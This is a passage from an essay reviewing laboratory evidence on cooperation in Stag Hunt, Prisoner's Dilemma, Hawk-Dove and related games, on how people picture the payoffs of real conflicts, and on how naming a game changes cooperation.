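The supplement to *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* plots cooperation among all participants against S − T, and the results for all values of T fall on almost the same curve. Cooperation was low when S − T was very negative, rose steadily between −10 and 0, and was high when it was above 0. As a group, people did not seem to distinguish the Stag Hunt from Hawk-Dove.

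The researchers suggest that people care about coming out ahead, because S − T reflects the gap between the players when only one cooperates. Another possible explanation is that S − T also measures how strongly the test for risk dominance favours cooperation. With R at 10 and P at 5, a player who thinks the other equally likely to make either move expects to gain (S − T + 5)/2 by cooperating instead of defecting. S − T averages −5 in both the Stag Hunt and the Hawk-Dove tables, and at −5 the test favours neither move. But no group followed this rule either. The smooth curve seems to come from combining people who attend to different payoffs, some of whom switch moves at a border between games and others (the envious) at a line that isn't a border.

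Players' mistakes must make the change in cooperation even more gradual. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) asked 100 students to rank the outcomes of eight games with three moves each, and to estimate how many opponents would make each move. The students then chose their own moves with these answers still on the screen. Only 54 percent of their choices were best replies to their own estimates when judged by money alone, and 57 percent when judged by their own rankings. Errors were rarer when they cost more. When T falls from just above R to just below it, defecting on a cooperator becomes an error but costs very little, so we shouldn't expect cooperation to jump at that point.

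### Stag Hunts in which few people hunt stag

Cooperation varies widely from one Stag Hunt to another, which the Barcelona average of 46 percent does not show. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight laboratory experiments in which 970 people played Stag Hunts with changing partners and no chance to talk. By the eighth round, the share hunting stag ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the payoffs.

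One of the eight experiments, by the economists Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), compared three games. In each, a player had to be at least 80 percent sure that the other would hunt stag to do better by hunting stag too. The games differed in how much a player lost by misplacing that trust. The table puts the games on a common scale, with P at 0 and R at 1.

| T | S | Hunting stag in round 1 | Hunting stag in round 8 |
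|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | −0.36 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 70% | 55% |
| −1 | −8 | 53% | 31% |

The first row includes people from a later experiment with the same payoffs. Fewer than 80 percent of people hunted stag at the start of each game, so hare was the better reply to an average opponent in all three. People gave up on stag fastest in the game where choosing it over hare lost them the most. Risk dominance alone would not have predicted this difference, since it is equally unfavourable to stag in all three games.

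Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment with sixteen Stag Hunts on the screen at once. R was 90 and P was 60 throughout. Seventy students played all sixteen games for fifteen rounds, with a new partner each round. The entries give the percentage who chose stag in the first and last rounds. Games in which stag was risk-dominant are in bold.

| | S = 10 | S = 20 | S = 30 | S = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
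| **T = 85** | 40 → 9 | 39 → 11 | 51 → 21 | 60 → 50 |
| **T = 65** | 44 → 10 | 47 → 20 | 56 → 36 | **73 → 84** |
| **T = 45** | 43 → 19 | **59 → 40** | **74 → 80** | **84 → 96** |
| **T = 25** | **63 → 57** | **73 → 91** | **81 → 96** | **84 → 97** |

In the top left corner, only 9 percent still hunted stag at the end, a lower rate of cooperation than the festival visitors showed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two groups differed in much besides the game, but making R the highest payoff clearly does not guarantee cooperation. Stag hunting declined in all eight games in which hare was risk-dominant, and rose in six of the other eight. Sessions with the same payoffs could also end very differently. With T at 25 and S at 10, more than 90 percent hunted stag at the end of one session and less than 20 percent at the end of another.

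Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain why people chose hare. Dal Bó and colleagues paid a second group in chances of winning a prize, which was meant to make them indifferent to risk, and that group behaved much like the first. Playing sixteen games at once mattered more. When other students played only one of the games throughout, with T at 65 and S at 20, stag hunting rose to high levels. In the same game, it fell to 20 percent among students who saw all sixteen. Hare was risk-dominant for both groups, so a group can escape the long-run tendency toward hare that Skyrms describes, at least over fifteen rounds.

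People may also be able to make the stag more attractive themselves. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025) reports an experiment in which over 600 people played Stag Hunts in pairs that stayed together for several rounds. Before each hunt, either player could pay to raise R for the rest of the match. Most pairs coordinated on the joint task, but coordination broke down in a minority. Players invested too little, since each paid the whole cost of an investment that benefited both, and pairs reached the best possible result in 43 percent of matches. Investing also seemed to signal that the player meant to cooperate, which a change of payoffs imposed from outside would not do.

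The motive for cooperating may also differ between games. *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation* (2019) attributes cooperation in the one-shot Stag Hunt to a wish for a larger total payoff rather than a wish to do the right thing.

### Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma

Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium at one threshold and risk-dominant only at a higher one. To find out which threshold matters, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, changing partners after every game. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12. They varied R and the chance of another round, which gave these rates of cooperation in the first round of a game:

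| Chance of another round | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10% (not an equilibrium) | 19% (equilibrium only) | 39% (also risk-dominant) |
| 3/4 | 26% (equilibrium only) | 61% (also risk-dominant) | 85% (also risk-dominant) |

The differences grew as players gained experience. In the first ten rounds of a session, players cooperated 29 percent of the time where cooperation was not an equilibrium, 31 percent where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and 47 percent where it was both. After more than a hundred rounds, the figures were 5.5, 22 and 71 percent. Most experienced players therefore defected when the game was repeated just enough to make it a Stag Hunt. Even where cooperation was risk-dominant, it fell between the first and last games in three of the nine sessions.

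Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) checked this in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, using data from 15 papers and 2,415 people. By the fifteenth game, first-round cooperation was 53 percent where cooperation was an equilibrium and 17 percent where it wasn't. It was 63 percent where cooperation was risk-dominant and 20 percent where it wasn't. The two comparisons look alike because cooperation is always an equilibrium when it is risk-dominant. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once.

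The equilibrium threshold ignores the sucker's payoff, S, so S best shows the difference between the two tests. In one small experiment in the pooled data, the chance of another round was three-quarters, well above the threshold for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. But a player who cooperated with a defector lost eight times what each player would have gained by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. By the seventh game, nobody cooperated in the first round. In another pair of experiments with the same payoffs, raising the chance of another round from 0.75 to 0.875 made cooperation risk-dominant. First-round cooperation in the seventh game was 30 percent instead of 5, a large difference, though most players still defected.

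Early experiments missed much of this because each person played only one repeated game, and people apparently have to learn that future rounds matter. In the pooled data, for one set of payoffs, raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases predicted cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in people's first game, but from 20 to 81 percent in their fifteenth.

People may also learn whether the game has a known end. Dal Bó found in 2005 that people cooperated more when the end was uncertain than in fixed-length games with the same average number of rounds. Lugovskyy and colleagues found no such difference in the level of contributions to a public good, though contributions fell more sharply by the last round when people knew it was coming.

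If a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a kind of Stag Hunt, people who take the risk in one should also tend to take it in the other, and two studies support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) report in *Coordination and Cooperation* that people who choose stag in a simple Stag Hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Gill and colleagues found that pairs with a higher average score on seven earlier Stag Hunts were more likely to reach the best result in their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

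*Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games* (Duffy and Fehr, 2025) used a Stag Hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma that differed only in T. Groups that had learned to cooperate in the repeated Stag Hunt did not keep cooperating when the game became a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though cooperation could still be an equilibrium. Players met anonymous, randomly chosen partners, so anyone who wanted to punish a defector usually had to punish someone else.

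These experiments support the Stag Hunt view well if it is taken to mean only that cooperation becomes possible. Its second threshold predicts behaviour much better than its first, but cooperation rises gradually as the payoffs move further beyond it. Groups close to the threshold can end up either cooperating or defecting.

### Giving way and taking turns

The Hawk-Dove view has been tested less thoroughly. It predicts that some people will cooperate and others defect. In the Barcelona tables, the mixed equilibrium averages 50 percent cooperation, not far from the actual 40 percent. But the same people cooperated 29 percent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the prediction is zero, and they cooperated more in the Stag Hunt than in Hawk-Dove. Only the pessimists, about a fifth of the players, cooperated in Hawk-Dove specifically because S was above P. The view's more distinctive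 prediction is that two players will settle into opposite roles, which they could not do because partners changed every round.

The Barcelona tables also reach only the boundary of Leader, because S never exceeds R. For Leader and Hero, the laboratory evidence still rests heavily on Guyer and Rapoport, who noted in 1969 that nobody had run an experiment on either game, although many had been run on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. They had pairs of inexperienced players play the two games, some knowing only their own payoffs and others knowing both players'. They measured cooperation by how often a pair reached a Pareto-efficient outcome and how the two players shared those outcomes. In both games, the Pareto-efficient outcomes are those in which exactly one player defects, so a pair who both always chose the move labelled "cooperate" would never reach one.

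Pairs did better in both games when they knew each other's payoffs. They also did better in Hero than in Leader, which is a little surprising. If the payoffs are the ranks 4 to 1 and both players randomise at the mixed equilibrium, exactly one of them departs half the time in Leader but only three-eighths of the time in Hero. Other payoffs could change that order, but the Hero pairs seem to have been coordinating and not just randomising. Knowing each other's payoffs would help them coordinate, because a player in Leader who sees only her own payoffs can tell that she gains by going first, but not that the other player would gain too.

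Later evidence on turn-taking comes mostly from neighbouring games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that people who play the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly usually take turns getting the outcome they prefer. GPT-4, an older language model, chose its own preferred option every round instead. *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies* also deals with coordination in a repeated game with partly opposed interests, but its players could watch each other act, so they could follow a partner's lead without guessing.

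In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, evidence of turn-taking is weaker still. Dal Bó's 2005 experiment included payoffs under which players could sustain alternation, but not steady mutual cooperation, as an equilibrium, and he found some signs that they alternated. When Fréchette and Yuksel changed the payoffs in a similar way partway through an experiment, cooperation quickly fell so low that it was hard to tell whether anyone was taking turns. Neither experiment shows what pairs would do if taking turns paid more than mutual cooperation, the case in which Neill's firms should alternate. The advice that players in Leader should agree on who goes first follows from the payoffs, but very few experiments have examined whether people reach such an agreement unaided.

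## Which game people think they are in

Researchers set the payoffs in laboratory games, but two colleagues in an argument or two governments in an arms race have to work out their own. If hardly any of them see their conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma, much of the debate about how people can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma concerns a situation they don't think they are in. Psychologists have tested whether people see conflicts this way by asking them to fill in the payoffs. Depending on how the psychologists ask, from almost none to about a third of the answers are Prisoner's Dilemmas.

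### Four games out of 576

In 2012, Halevy, Chou and Murnighan reported seven studies of how people picture conflict. In the first two, they asked people to put a conflict into a two-by-two table. More than 70 percent drew one of four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Hawk-Dove and Maximizing Difference. Each game accounts for four of the 576 possible tables, including versions with the rows or columns swapped, so people who ranked the outcomes at random would draw one of these games about 3 percent of the time.

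Maximizing Difference has R > T > S > P, which makes it a form of Harmony, so a player has no reason to defect unless he wants to beat the other player. If the payoffs are the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 instead of 4, but the cooperator gets only 2, so the defector finishes ahead instead of level.

Two assumptions produce exactly these four games. In an interview with Krakovsky (2013), Halevy says people assume that they will do better if the other side cooperates, and that what matters to them matters to the other side too. The first assumption puts both R and T above both S and P. R can still rank above or below T, and S above or below P, so there are four possible rankings. The second assumption gives both players the same ranking, which leaves four games instead of sixteen.

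People who saw a Prisoner's Dilemma or Hawk-Dove tended to think of a negotiation as a fixed pie, in which one side can gain only what the other loses, unlike people who saw the other two games. In later studies in the series, the game people had in mind affected how much they cooperated, whether they took the other side's perspective and whether they used deception. It also influenced how their counterparts saw them and what the counterparts expected from the negotiation.

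Even in these studies, most people did not see a Prisoner's Dilemma. Fischer, Avrashi and Givon (2024) report in *Subjective game structures* that 22 to 32 percent of people saw one in the negotiation scenarios.

People on the same side of a conflict can disagree about which game they are in. *Perceiving intergroup conflict* (Halevy, Sagiv and colleagues, 2006) reports four studies of how people saw the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Whether they saw it as Hawk-Dove, a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma was related to how they voted, how religious they were and how strongly they identified with their nation. In two of the studies, making people more aware of their need for security or for definite answers changed which game they chose.

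In *Games Groups Play*, Halevy, Chou and Murnighan (2011) argue that members of a group often see different games because they have different goals. Halevy told Krakovsky that this makes it hard for a leader to find a strategy everyone will accept. Members who see Hawk-Dove may favour brinkmanship, while those who see a Stag Hunt may want concessions that build trust.

### Best and worst outcomes at work

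Halevy, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *Mental Models at Work*, replaced the payoff table with two questions. They asked people which of two outcomes was best for them in a conflict, and which of two others was worst. The two answers together pick out one of the four games:

| | Worst: I cooperate, they compete | Worst: we both compete |
|---|---|---|
| **Best: I compete, they cooperate** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Hawk-Dove |
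| **Best: we both cooperate** | Stag Hunt | Maximizing Difference |

In the first of their studies, 84 percent of 413 adults said that mutual cooperation was best, and 53 percent said that cooperating alone was worst. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting alone is best and cooperating alone is worst, so at most 16 percent can have had that game in mind. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be about 8.5 percent.

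In one study, 494 American employees answered the two questions, and the researchers then sent them a weekly survey for twelve weeks. Those who had chosen mutual cooperation as best reported less hostility, less ostracism and less abuse from supervisors than the minority who thought it best to compete against a cooperator, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.45. Beliefs about the worst outcome had no consistent connection with such experiences, so the comparison between the payoffs T and R mattered much more than the one between P and S.

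Competitive beliefs and mistreatment seem to influence each other. Employees who reported more mistreatment during the twelve weeks had more competitive beliefs at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their beliefs at the start. When Halevy's team asked other people to imagine a colleague with competitive beliefs, they said they would ignore, ridicule or yell at the colleague. Someone who sees a conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma or Hawk-Dove may therefore provoke reactions that help turn it into one.

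However, the employees reported both their own beliefs and their own mistreatment. Someone who is quick to see hostility might score high on both without having provoked anyone. Many also dropped out, and only 258 completed the last weekly survey.

### Payoffs chosen from pictures

Fischer and colleagues let people describe a conflict in their own terms before giving any payoffs. Each of the 141 participants, recruited at the University of Haifa, read about two of eight invented conflicts and took one side in each. The participants thought of two things each side could do, which made four possible outcomes, and listed five consequences of every outcome for each side. They then showed how good or bad those consequences were by choosing pictures, such as a jar with more or less sand or a tree with more or fewer leaves. Another group had already rated the pictures from worst to best, so the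 researchers could convert the choices into numbers.

In 61 percent of the resulting games, a single outcome was best for both sides. Another 23 percent were games like Hawk-Dove, in which at least one player is dissatisfied with the natural outcome and can upset it by switching moves or threatening to. Fewer than 3 percent resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Fischer and colleagues call games in which the same outcome is best for every player "no-conflict" games. The label is too optimistic, because the category includes the Stag Hunt, and in one of Dal Bó and colleagues' Stag Hunts only 9 percent of players were still choosing stag at the end.

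The low share of Prisoner's Dilemmas is also less striking than it looks. If people ranked the outcomes at random, the two players would have the same best outcome a quarter of the time, but the rankings would form a Prisoner's Dilemma only 4 times in 576, or 0.7 percent. Imprecise answers can lower the share too, because a Prisoner's Dilemma requires three correct comparisons for each player. If people who see a Prisoner's Dilemma have a 90 percent chance of getting each comparison right, independently of the others, only 53 percent will get all six right. But errors of that size would only halve the share, so they couldn't reduce it from a quarter or a third to less than 3 percent.

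To find out whether people had a settled view of each conflict, the researchers asked them to repeat the whole task about a week later, and 121 did. They compared each person's games with an index that runs from 0.5 to 10 and measures whether two games have the same dominant moves, equilibria and other strategic properties. Pairs of random games score about 5.4. Games that the same person made in one session with two sets of pictures scored between 8.6 and 9.3 on average. After a week, the results depended heavily on the conflict:

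| Invented conflict | Games with a common best outcome | Similarity after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Two countries that need each other's help to use their resources | 84% | 8.4 |
| A stateless people seeking independence from a powerful country | 42% | 5.9 |
| A kibbutz divided over private property | about 55% | 5.3 |
| Rich and poor groups divided over a drug cartel | about 40% | 5.2 |

In the kibbutz and cartel conflicts, a person's games from the two sessions were no more alike than random ones. One reason may be that participants thought up the moves afresh each time, so they may have had different actions in mind. Independent judges matched the moves from the two sessions, and the researchers dropped the pairs the judges couldn't match.

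The high scores also can't distinguish a stable personal view from one that nearly everybody shares, because they come from comparing each person's games with random ones. If 84 percent of people see a common best outcome in the first conflict, two different people will often produce similar games. A better test would have compared each person's games with those that other people made about the same conflict.

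The same method gave similar results for a real conflict. *Subjective Game Structures*, a 2025 follow-up, collected games from Israelis and Palestinians between March 2019 and February 2020. In 72 percent of the Israeli games and 41 percent of the Palestinian ones, the same outcome was best for both players, and it was nearly always mutual cooperation. Almost none of the games resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma.

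These percentages cover only 67 of the 141 Israelis and 75 of the 86 Palestinians, because the researchers dropped games in which judges couldn't tell a cooperative move from a confrontational one. The Israelis came from a university, and the Palestinians were visiting Israel for personal reasons, so neither group is necessarily typical.

### Why a Prisoner's Dilemma is hard to picture

People may also draw few Prisoner's Dilemmas because the game is hard to hold in mind. Devetag and Warglien point out that a player has to combine two rankings of the same four outcomes, and that some pairs of rankings are easier to combine than others. The two rankings are identical in a pure coordination game, opposite in a game of pure conflict, and neither identical nor opposite in Hawk-Dove and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

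A diagram shows why the Prisoner's Dilemma is the harder of these two games. The outcomes sit in a line from Ann's best to her worst, and curves above the line join Ben's best outcome to his second-best, his second-best to his third, and his third to his worst. In Hawk-Dove, Ann's order is T, R, S, P and Ben's order for the same outcomes is S, R, T, P, so the curves join S to R, R to T, and T to P without crossing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann's order is T, R, P, S and Ben's is S, R, P, T, so the curve from S to R crosses the one from P to T.

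Devetag and Warglien argue that people can break the rankings into nested parts, like phrases in a sentence, when no curves cross, but have to keep everything in mind at once when some do. By this test, the Stag Hunt is no harder than Hawk-Dove, but Maximizing Difference is as hard as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In their first experiment, 70 people had to choose four squares out of sixteen that fitted one order of size and another of shade. In the second, 68 students did the same task knowing that shade stood for one player's payoffs and size for the other's, and that they would later play the games. They had two minutes for each game. The table gives the percentage who got each one right:

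| Structure | Squares only | Squares as payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 94% | 87% |
| Pure conflict | 77% | 78% |
| Hawk-Dove | 66% | 66% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 44% | 51% |

In the first experiment, 35 of the 39 people who failed on the Prisoner's Dilemma made the two orders either identical or opposite, turning a mixture of common and opposed interests into purely common or purely opposed ones. People who could remember longer strings of digits made fewer mistakes overall, but memory made no clear difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because it was hard even for people with good memories.

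Students who misread a game mostly played well in the game they had imagined. Devetag and Warglien analysed 40 mistaken versions of Hawk-Dove and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in 35 of them the student chose a best reply for that version. Of the 23 students with a mistaken Prisoner's Dilemma, 21 had a dominant move in their version, and 18 of those played it. Eight of the 23 chose the move that was cooperative in the true game, and for seven of them it was a dominant or equilibrium move in their own version.

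This suggests that some apparent cooperators are playing another game. But misunderstanding didn't make cooperation more common. About a third of the students cooperated, whether or not they had represented the Prisoner's Dilemma correctly. Mistakes of this kind can't explain why those who had represented it correctly cooperated.

The error rates come from an artificial task in which students had to build a game from two abstract rankings. The rates show how hard it is to combine two rankings, but not how often people misread a familiar quarrel.

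### What the superpowers thought of each other

A player can also rank the outcomes easily for herself but get the other side's ranking wrong. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, examined whether this had happened in the nuclear arms race, which game theorists usually modelled as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Plous used surveys of the United States Senate and of people standing in for Soviet leaders, as well as public statements from both countries.

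Plous concluded that the superpowers were in a "perceptual dilemma", in which the two sides have different ideas of the payoffs and neither is right. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, sets out its conditions:

| | First choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's own ranking | both reduce their weapons | only the other side arms |
| What each thinks the other wants | to be the only one armed | |

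Each side's own ranking fits a Stag Hunt, but each thinks the other would rather exploit it than cooperate. The same mistake led Ann and Ben to defect in the hypergame where both had Stag Hunt payoffs. If Plous is right, reassurance should work better than it would in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the 1993 article, Plous suggests that a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives could solve a perceptual dilemma.

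The surveys are weaker evidence about what the governments wanted. A senator has every reason to say he would like both sides to disarm, regardless of what he would do if the Soviet Union disarmed first. Plous accepted in 1993 that the two countries' preferences had resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma during much of the Cold War, and argued only that the perceptual dilemma had become the more accurate model. In a survey of Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace groups, respondents saw a Prisoner's Dilemma between the superpowers more often than a perceptual dilemma.

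### Why the answers differ so much

Halevy, Chou and Murnighan's four games are all symmetric, so none of them fits someone who most wants mutual disarmament but thinks the other side wants to be the only one armed. If such views are common, a payoff table may be a poor way to find them, because its layout encourages people to give both sides the same ranking.

In the master's thesis *Constructing Conflict Templates*, Steinmann (2026) tested the effect of the layout by asking 268 people to make up a conflict and evaluate its outcomes. Symmetric games were produced by 51 percent of those who filled in a table for both sides at once, 47 percent of those who filled in one side at a time, and 29 percent of those who ranked written descriptions of the outcomes. People who used tables also produced more competitive games than those who ranked descriptions.

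Steinmann found that only 13 percent of all the games exactly matched one of Halevy, Chou and Murnighan's four, whereas they had found 70 percent. Many people had given two outcomes the same payoff, so Steinmann also counted games with the right dominant moves and equilibria, which raised the share to 51 percent. Random tables are more likely to pass this looser test. A random ranking is equally likely to make a player always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player or do the opposite. If the test requires only that both players have the same pattern, a quarter of random tables would pass, or about 6 percent for each game. Only the Stag Hunt, at 32 percent of the games, was clearly more common than that. Hawk-Dove made up 9 percent, Maximizing Difference 6 percent and the Prisoner's Dilemma 4 percent.

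The estimates for the Prisoner's Dilemma can now be set side by side:

| Source | What people did | Share of Prisoner's Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Halevy, Chou and Murnighan, 2012 | ranked outcomes of negotiations in a table | 22–32% |
| Halevy and colleagues, on work | chose their best and worst outcomes in a conflict | at most 16% |
| Steinmann, tables | rated outcomes of a conflict they made up | 5% |
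| Steinmann, descriptions | ranked written outcomes of a conflict they made up | 1% |
| Fischer and colleagues | described invented conflicts and chose pictures | under 3% |
| *Subjective Game Structures* | described a real conflict and chose pictures | almost none |

The table format seems to explain only part of the gap, because the share in Steinmann's tables was still just 5 percent. The subject probably matters too. Halevy, Chou and Murnighan asked about negotiations, where people may expect each side to press its advantage, while more than half of the conflicts in Steinmann's study came from daily life. Whether a conflict is real or invented seems to matter less, because the picture method produced hardly any Prisoner's Dilemmas for either kind.

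Letting people come up with the moves themselves may also favour cooperation. Someone who has just thought of "sign a peace agreement" as a possible move will naturally see both sides signing as a good result. A table with the moves already labelled makes the temptation to exploit the other side obvious.

Most of the participants in Haifa and in Steinmann's study were young and well educated, so their answers may not represent those of people who run governments or firms. But most respondents in the larger surveys of American employees also ranked mutual cooperation first. Of Steinmann's participants, 59 percent knew some game theory, which should have made them more likely to draw the Prisoner's Dilemma.

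A harder problem is that neither Fischer and colleagues nor Steinmann had people play the games they produced. People can say that mutual cooperation is best without risking anything. In Devetag and Warglien's experiment, the students who misread games did usually act on their own version, which suggests that stated payoffs can predict choices. But a third of those who represented the Prisoner's Dilemma correctly didn't make its dominant move, so the link is weakest in the game at issue.

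The picture method also measures effective payoffs, because participants listed what each side would experience before they judged the outcomes. A conflict that is a Prisoner's Dilemma in land and money could become a Stag Hunt once people count grief and fear. The rarity of Prisoner's Dilemmas in these studies is therefore a reason not to predict what people will do from land and money alone, though it doesn't show that theorists have the land and money payoffs wrong.

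## Whether a new description changes wants, expectations or who is deciding

Experimenters can also keep the payoffs fixed and change only how they describe the game, such as by renaming it. If people then cooperate more, the given payoffs can't explain the increase, because they haven't changed. The new description may have changed what the players want or what they expect of each other, or it may have led them to treat the choice as one they make together.

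### The name of the game

*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* cites a 1974 study in which people cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma when told it represented international negotiations than when told it represented economic bargaining.

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2004. They had 48 male college students play a seven-round Prisoner's Dilemma, called the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. In the first round, about a third cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds in the Community Game. The researchers had chosen players whom their peers named as likely or unlikely to cooperate, but these reputations didn't predict what the players did.

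In a second experiment, 40 Israeli trainee pilots also cooperated more when the game had a communal name, the "Kommuna Game", than when it was called the "Bursa Game", after the stock exchange. Mollerstrom recounts that the pilots expected this difference, but their flight instructors, who didn't play, did not. Pilots who expected others to cooperate in the first round tended to cooperate themselves in the Kommuna Game but not in the Bursa Game. The same expectation went with different choices, which suggests that the name changed what the pilots wanted. But there were seven rounds, and pilots in the two games may have had different expectations about the later ones.

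Researchers can also change how they display the payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, an experimenter can describe cooperating as "the other player gets 3" and defecting as "you get 1 and the other player gets 1". Players then add up what they receive from both moves, and the totals are the same as in the matrix. Crosetto and Mantovani (2012), in *Availability of Information and Representation Effects in the Centipede Game*, report that people generally cooperate more when they see the game this way, probably because it draws attention to giving and receiving.

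In their own experiment, 210 people played a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take most of a growing sum. Players continued for longer when the display showed each step as a loss to one player and a gain to the other than when it showed the final payoffs. But they continued just as long when they had only a formula for the payoffs, with no mention of giving. Another possible explanation is therefore that both groups found it harder to see where the game was heading than players who saw the final payoffs.

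### When an expectation can lead to cooperation

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, used a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with students in Stockholm to separate wants from expectations. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 80, 50, 20 and 5 Swedish kronor. When both players chose at the same time, 26 percent cooperated if the game was called the "Stock Market Game" and 45 percent if it was called the "Community Game".

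If Ann cares only about her own money, she does better by defecting whatever she expects Ben to do. A change in her expectations can lead her to cooperate only if her effective payoffs define a different game, and only some games allow this. If she is an altruist who gives Ben's payoff half the weight of her own, these amounts of money give her the payoffs of Hawk-Dove, where expecting Ben to cooperate is a reason to defect. In a Stag Hunt, the same expectation would be a reason to cooperate.

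Dislike of being ahead can produce a Stag Hunt. Suppose Ann loses 0.7 kronor in satisfaction for every krona by which she ends up ahead of Ben. T falls from 80 to 27.5, and the other payoffs stay the same. She then does better by cooperating if she thinks the chance that he will cooperate is above 40 percent. If she correctly guesses how many people cooperate under each name, she will defect in the Stock Market Game and cooperate in the Community Game. Her wants are the same in both. (They are unusually generous, though: anyone who minds being ahead this much would split a windfall evenly with a stranger.)

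In a Stag Hunt, the game's name can affect behaviour just by suggesting which equilibrium to expect. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, imagine a Stag Hunt in which two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each. Players might well hunt stag if the game is called the "let's-get-9 game" and hare if it is called the "let's-get-7 game".

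### Taking away the other player's choice

Ellingsen and colleagues then ran a version in which a computer chose for the other player, who knew nothing about the game. The computer cooperated as often as real players had under the same name, though participants weren't told the rate. Cooperation was 27 percent in the Stock Market Game and 29 percent in the Community Game, so the effect of the name almost disappeared.

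This is hard to reconcile with the idea that "Community" simply makes people more generous, since the other player still received the money. It also fits poorly with the explanation that people dislike being ahead, unless they expected the computer to cooperate less often than a person would.

The researchers prefer a model in which some players are altruists, but only towards people who aren't selfish and aren't ahead of them. A person who cooperates shows that he is one of these altruists, but a computer's choice to cooperate on his behalf shows nothing about him. If the altruists value the other player's payoff as much as their own, they need to make up at least half the population to sustain cooperation with real opponents, and more than four-fifths with the computer.

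Perhaps people cooperate in a Community Game to look good. The researchers tested this by letting the passive player see the game and the choice, and the name still had no significant effect. (Someone might of course care more about the opinion of a person who is also choosing.)

In the last experiment, one player moved first and the other responded. A second mover in a Stag Hunt doesn't have to guess what the first mover will do, so a name that only changes expectations should not affect her choice, while one that makes her more generous should make her more likely to repay cooperation. The researchers asked second movers what they would do after each possible first move, and their answers were almost the same under both names. First movers also cooperated at similar rates under both.

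I think this is good evidence that the name works by changing expectations, but it isn't conclusive. All the participants in the sequential experiment came from the Stockholm School of Economics, where the name had raised cooperation in the simultaneous game from 21 to 35 percent. With 272 people divided between two roles and two names, a test would miss a difference of that size about four times in ten. The sequential experiment also took place in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Mollerstrom acknowledges that students may have reacted differently to the words "stock market" by then.

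Asking people how they would respond to each possible move may itself have had an effect. *Norm shifts under the strategy method* reports that people asked this way consider reciprocity a stronger norm than fairness, while people who make a single simultaneous choice consider fairness the stronger norm. If the question already makes people think of reciprocity, the game's name may have little further effect.

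Dictator games avoid this problem, because one person divides a sum of money and the other has no decision to make. In *Do People Care about Social Context?*, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) looked for effects of names in such games. According to Mollerstrom, the data showed none.

### A community that lowers expectations

If names affect cooperation by changing expectations, the word "community" should reduce cooperation among people who expect little of their communities. Dufwenberg and colleagues found this in Bonn. They put 255 people, mostly students, into groups of three and gave each person 20 tokens. Each token contributed to a group project paid half a token to every member, so the giver lost half a token and the group as a whole gained half a token.

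Participants contributed an average of 5.2 tokens when the instructions referred to "the experiment" and 3.5 when they referred to "the community experiment". Those who read the "community" version also expected others to contribute less, 5.3 tokens instead of 6.6. The researchers suggest that *Gemeinschaft*, the German word for "community", has authoritarian associations in Germany and may make students think of shared kitchens that nobody cleans.

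They repeated part of the experiment with 48 students at St. Gallen, a small Swiss university with a strong community spirit. Under the neutral name, these students behaved much like those in Bonn. Under the community name, they expected and contributed significantly more than the Bonn students. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports another reversal, in a repeated game in which some players moved before others. People contributed more when the game was called the Wall Street game than when it was called the Community game, and the difference disappeared once the researchers took the players' beliefs into account.

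However, some beliefs affect what people want. Dufwenberg and colleagues give the example of a dictator who has $1,000 to divide and hates to disappoint people. She might give away half in the "let's-split-a-grand game" and small change in the "German tipping game", because the name changes how much she thinks the recipient expects. The recipient has no move for her to predict, so this belief affects her choice by changing how she ranks the outcomes.

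The Bonn experiment therefore also asked people what they thought others expected. People who thought others expected more contributed more, as did people who expected others to give more. But the two kinds of belief were so closely related that the experiment could hardly separate them. Participants also stated their beliefs after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choices.

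### What should we do?

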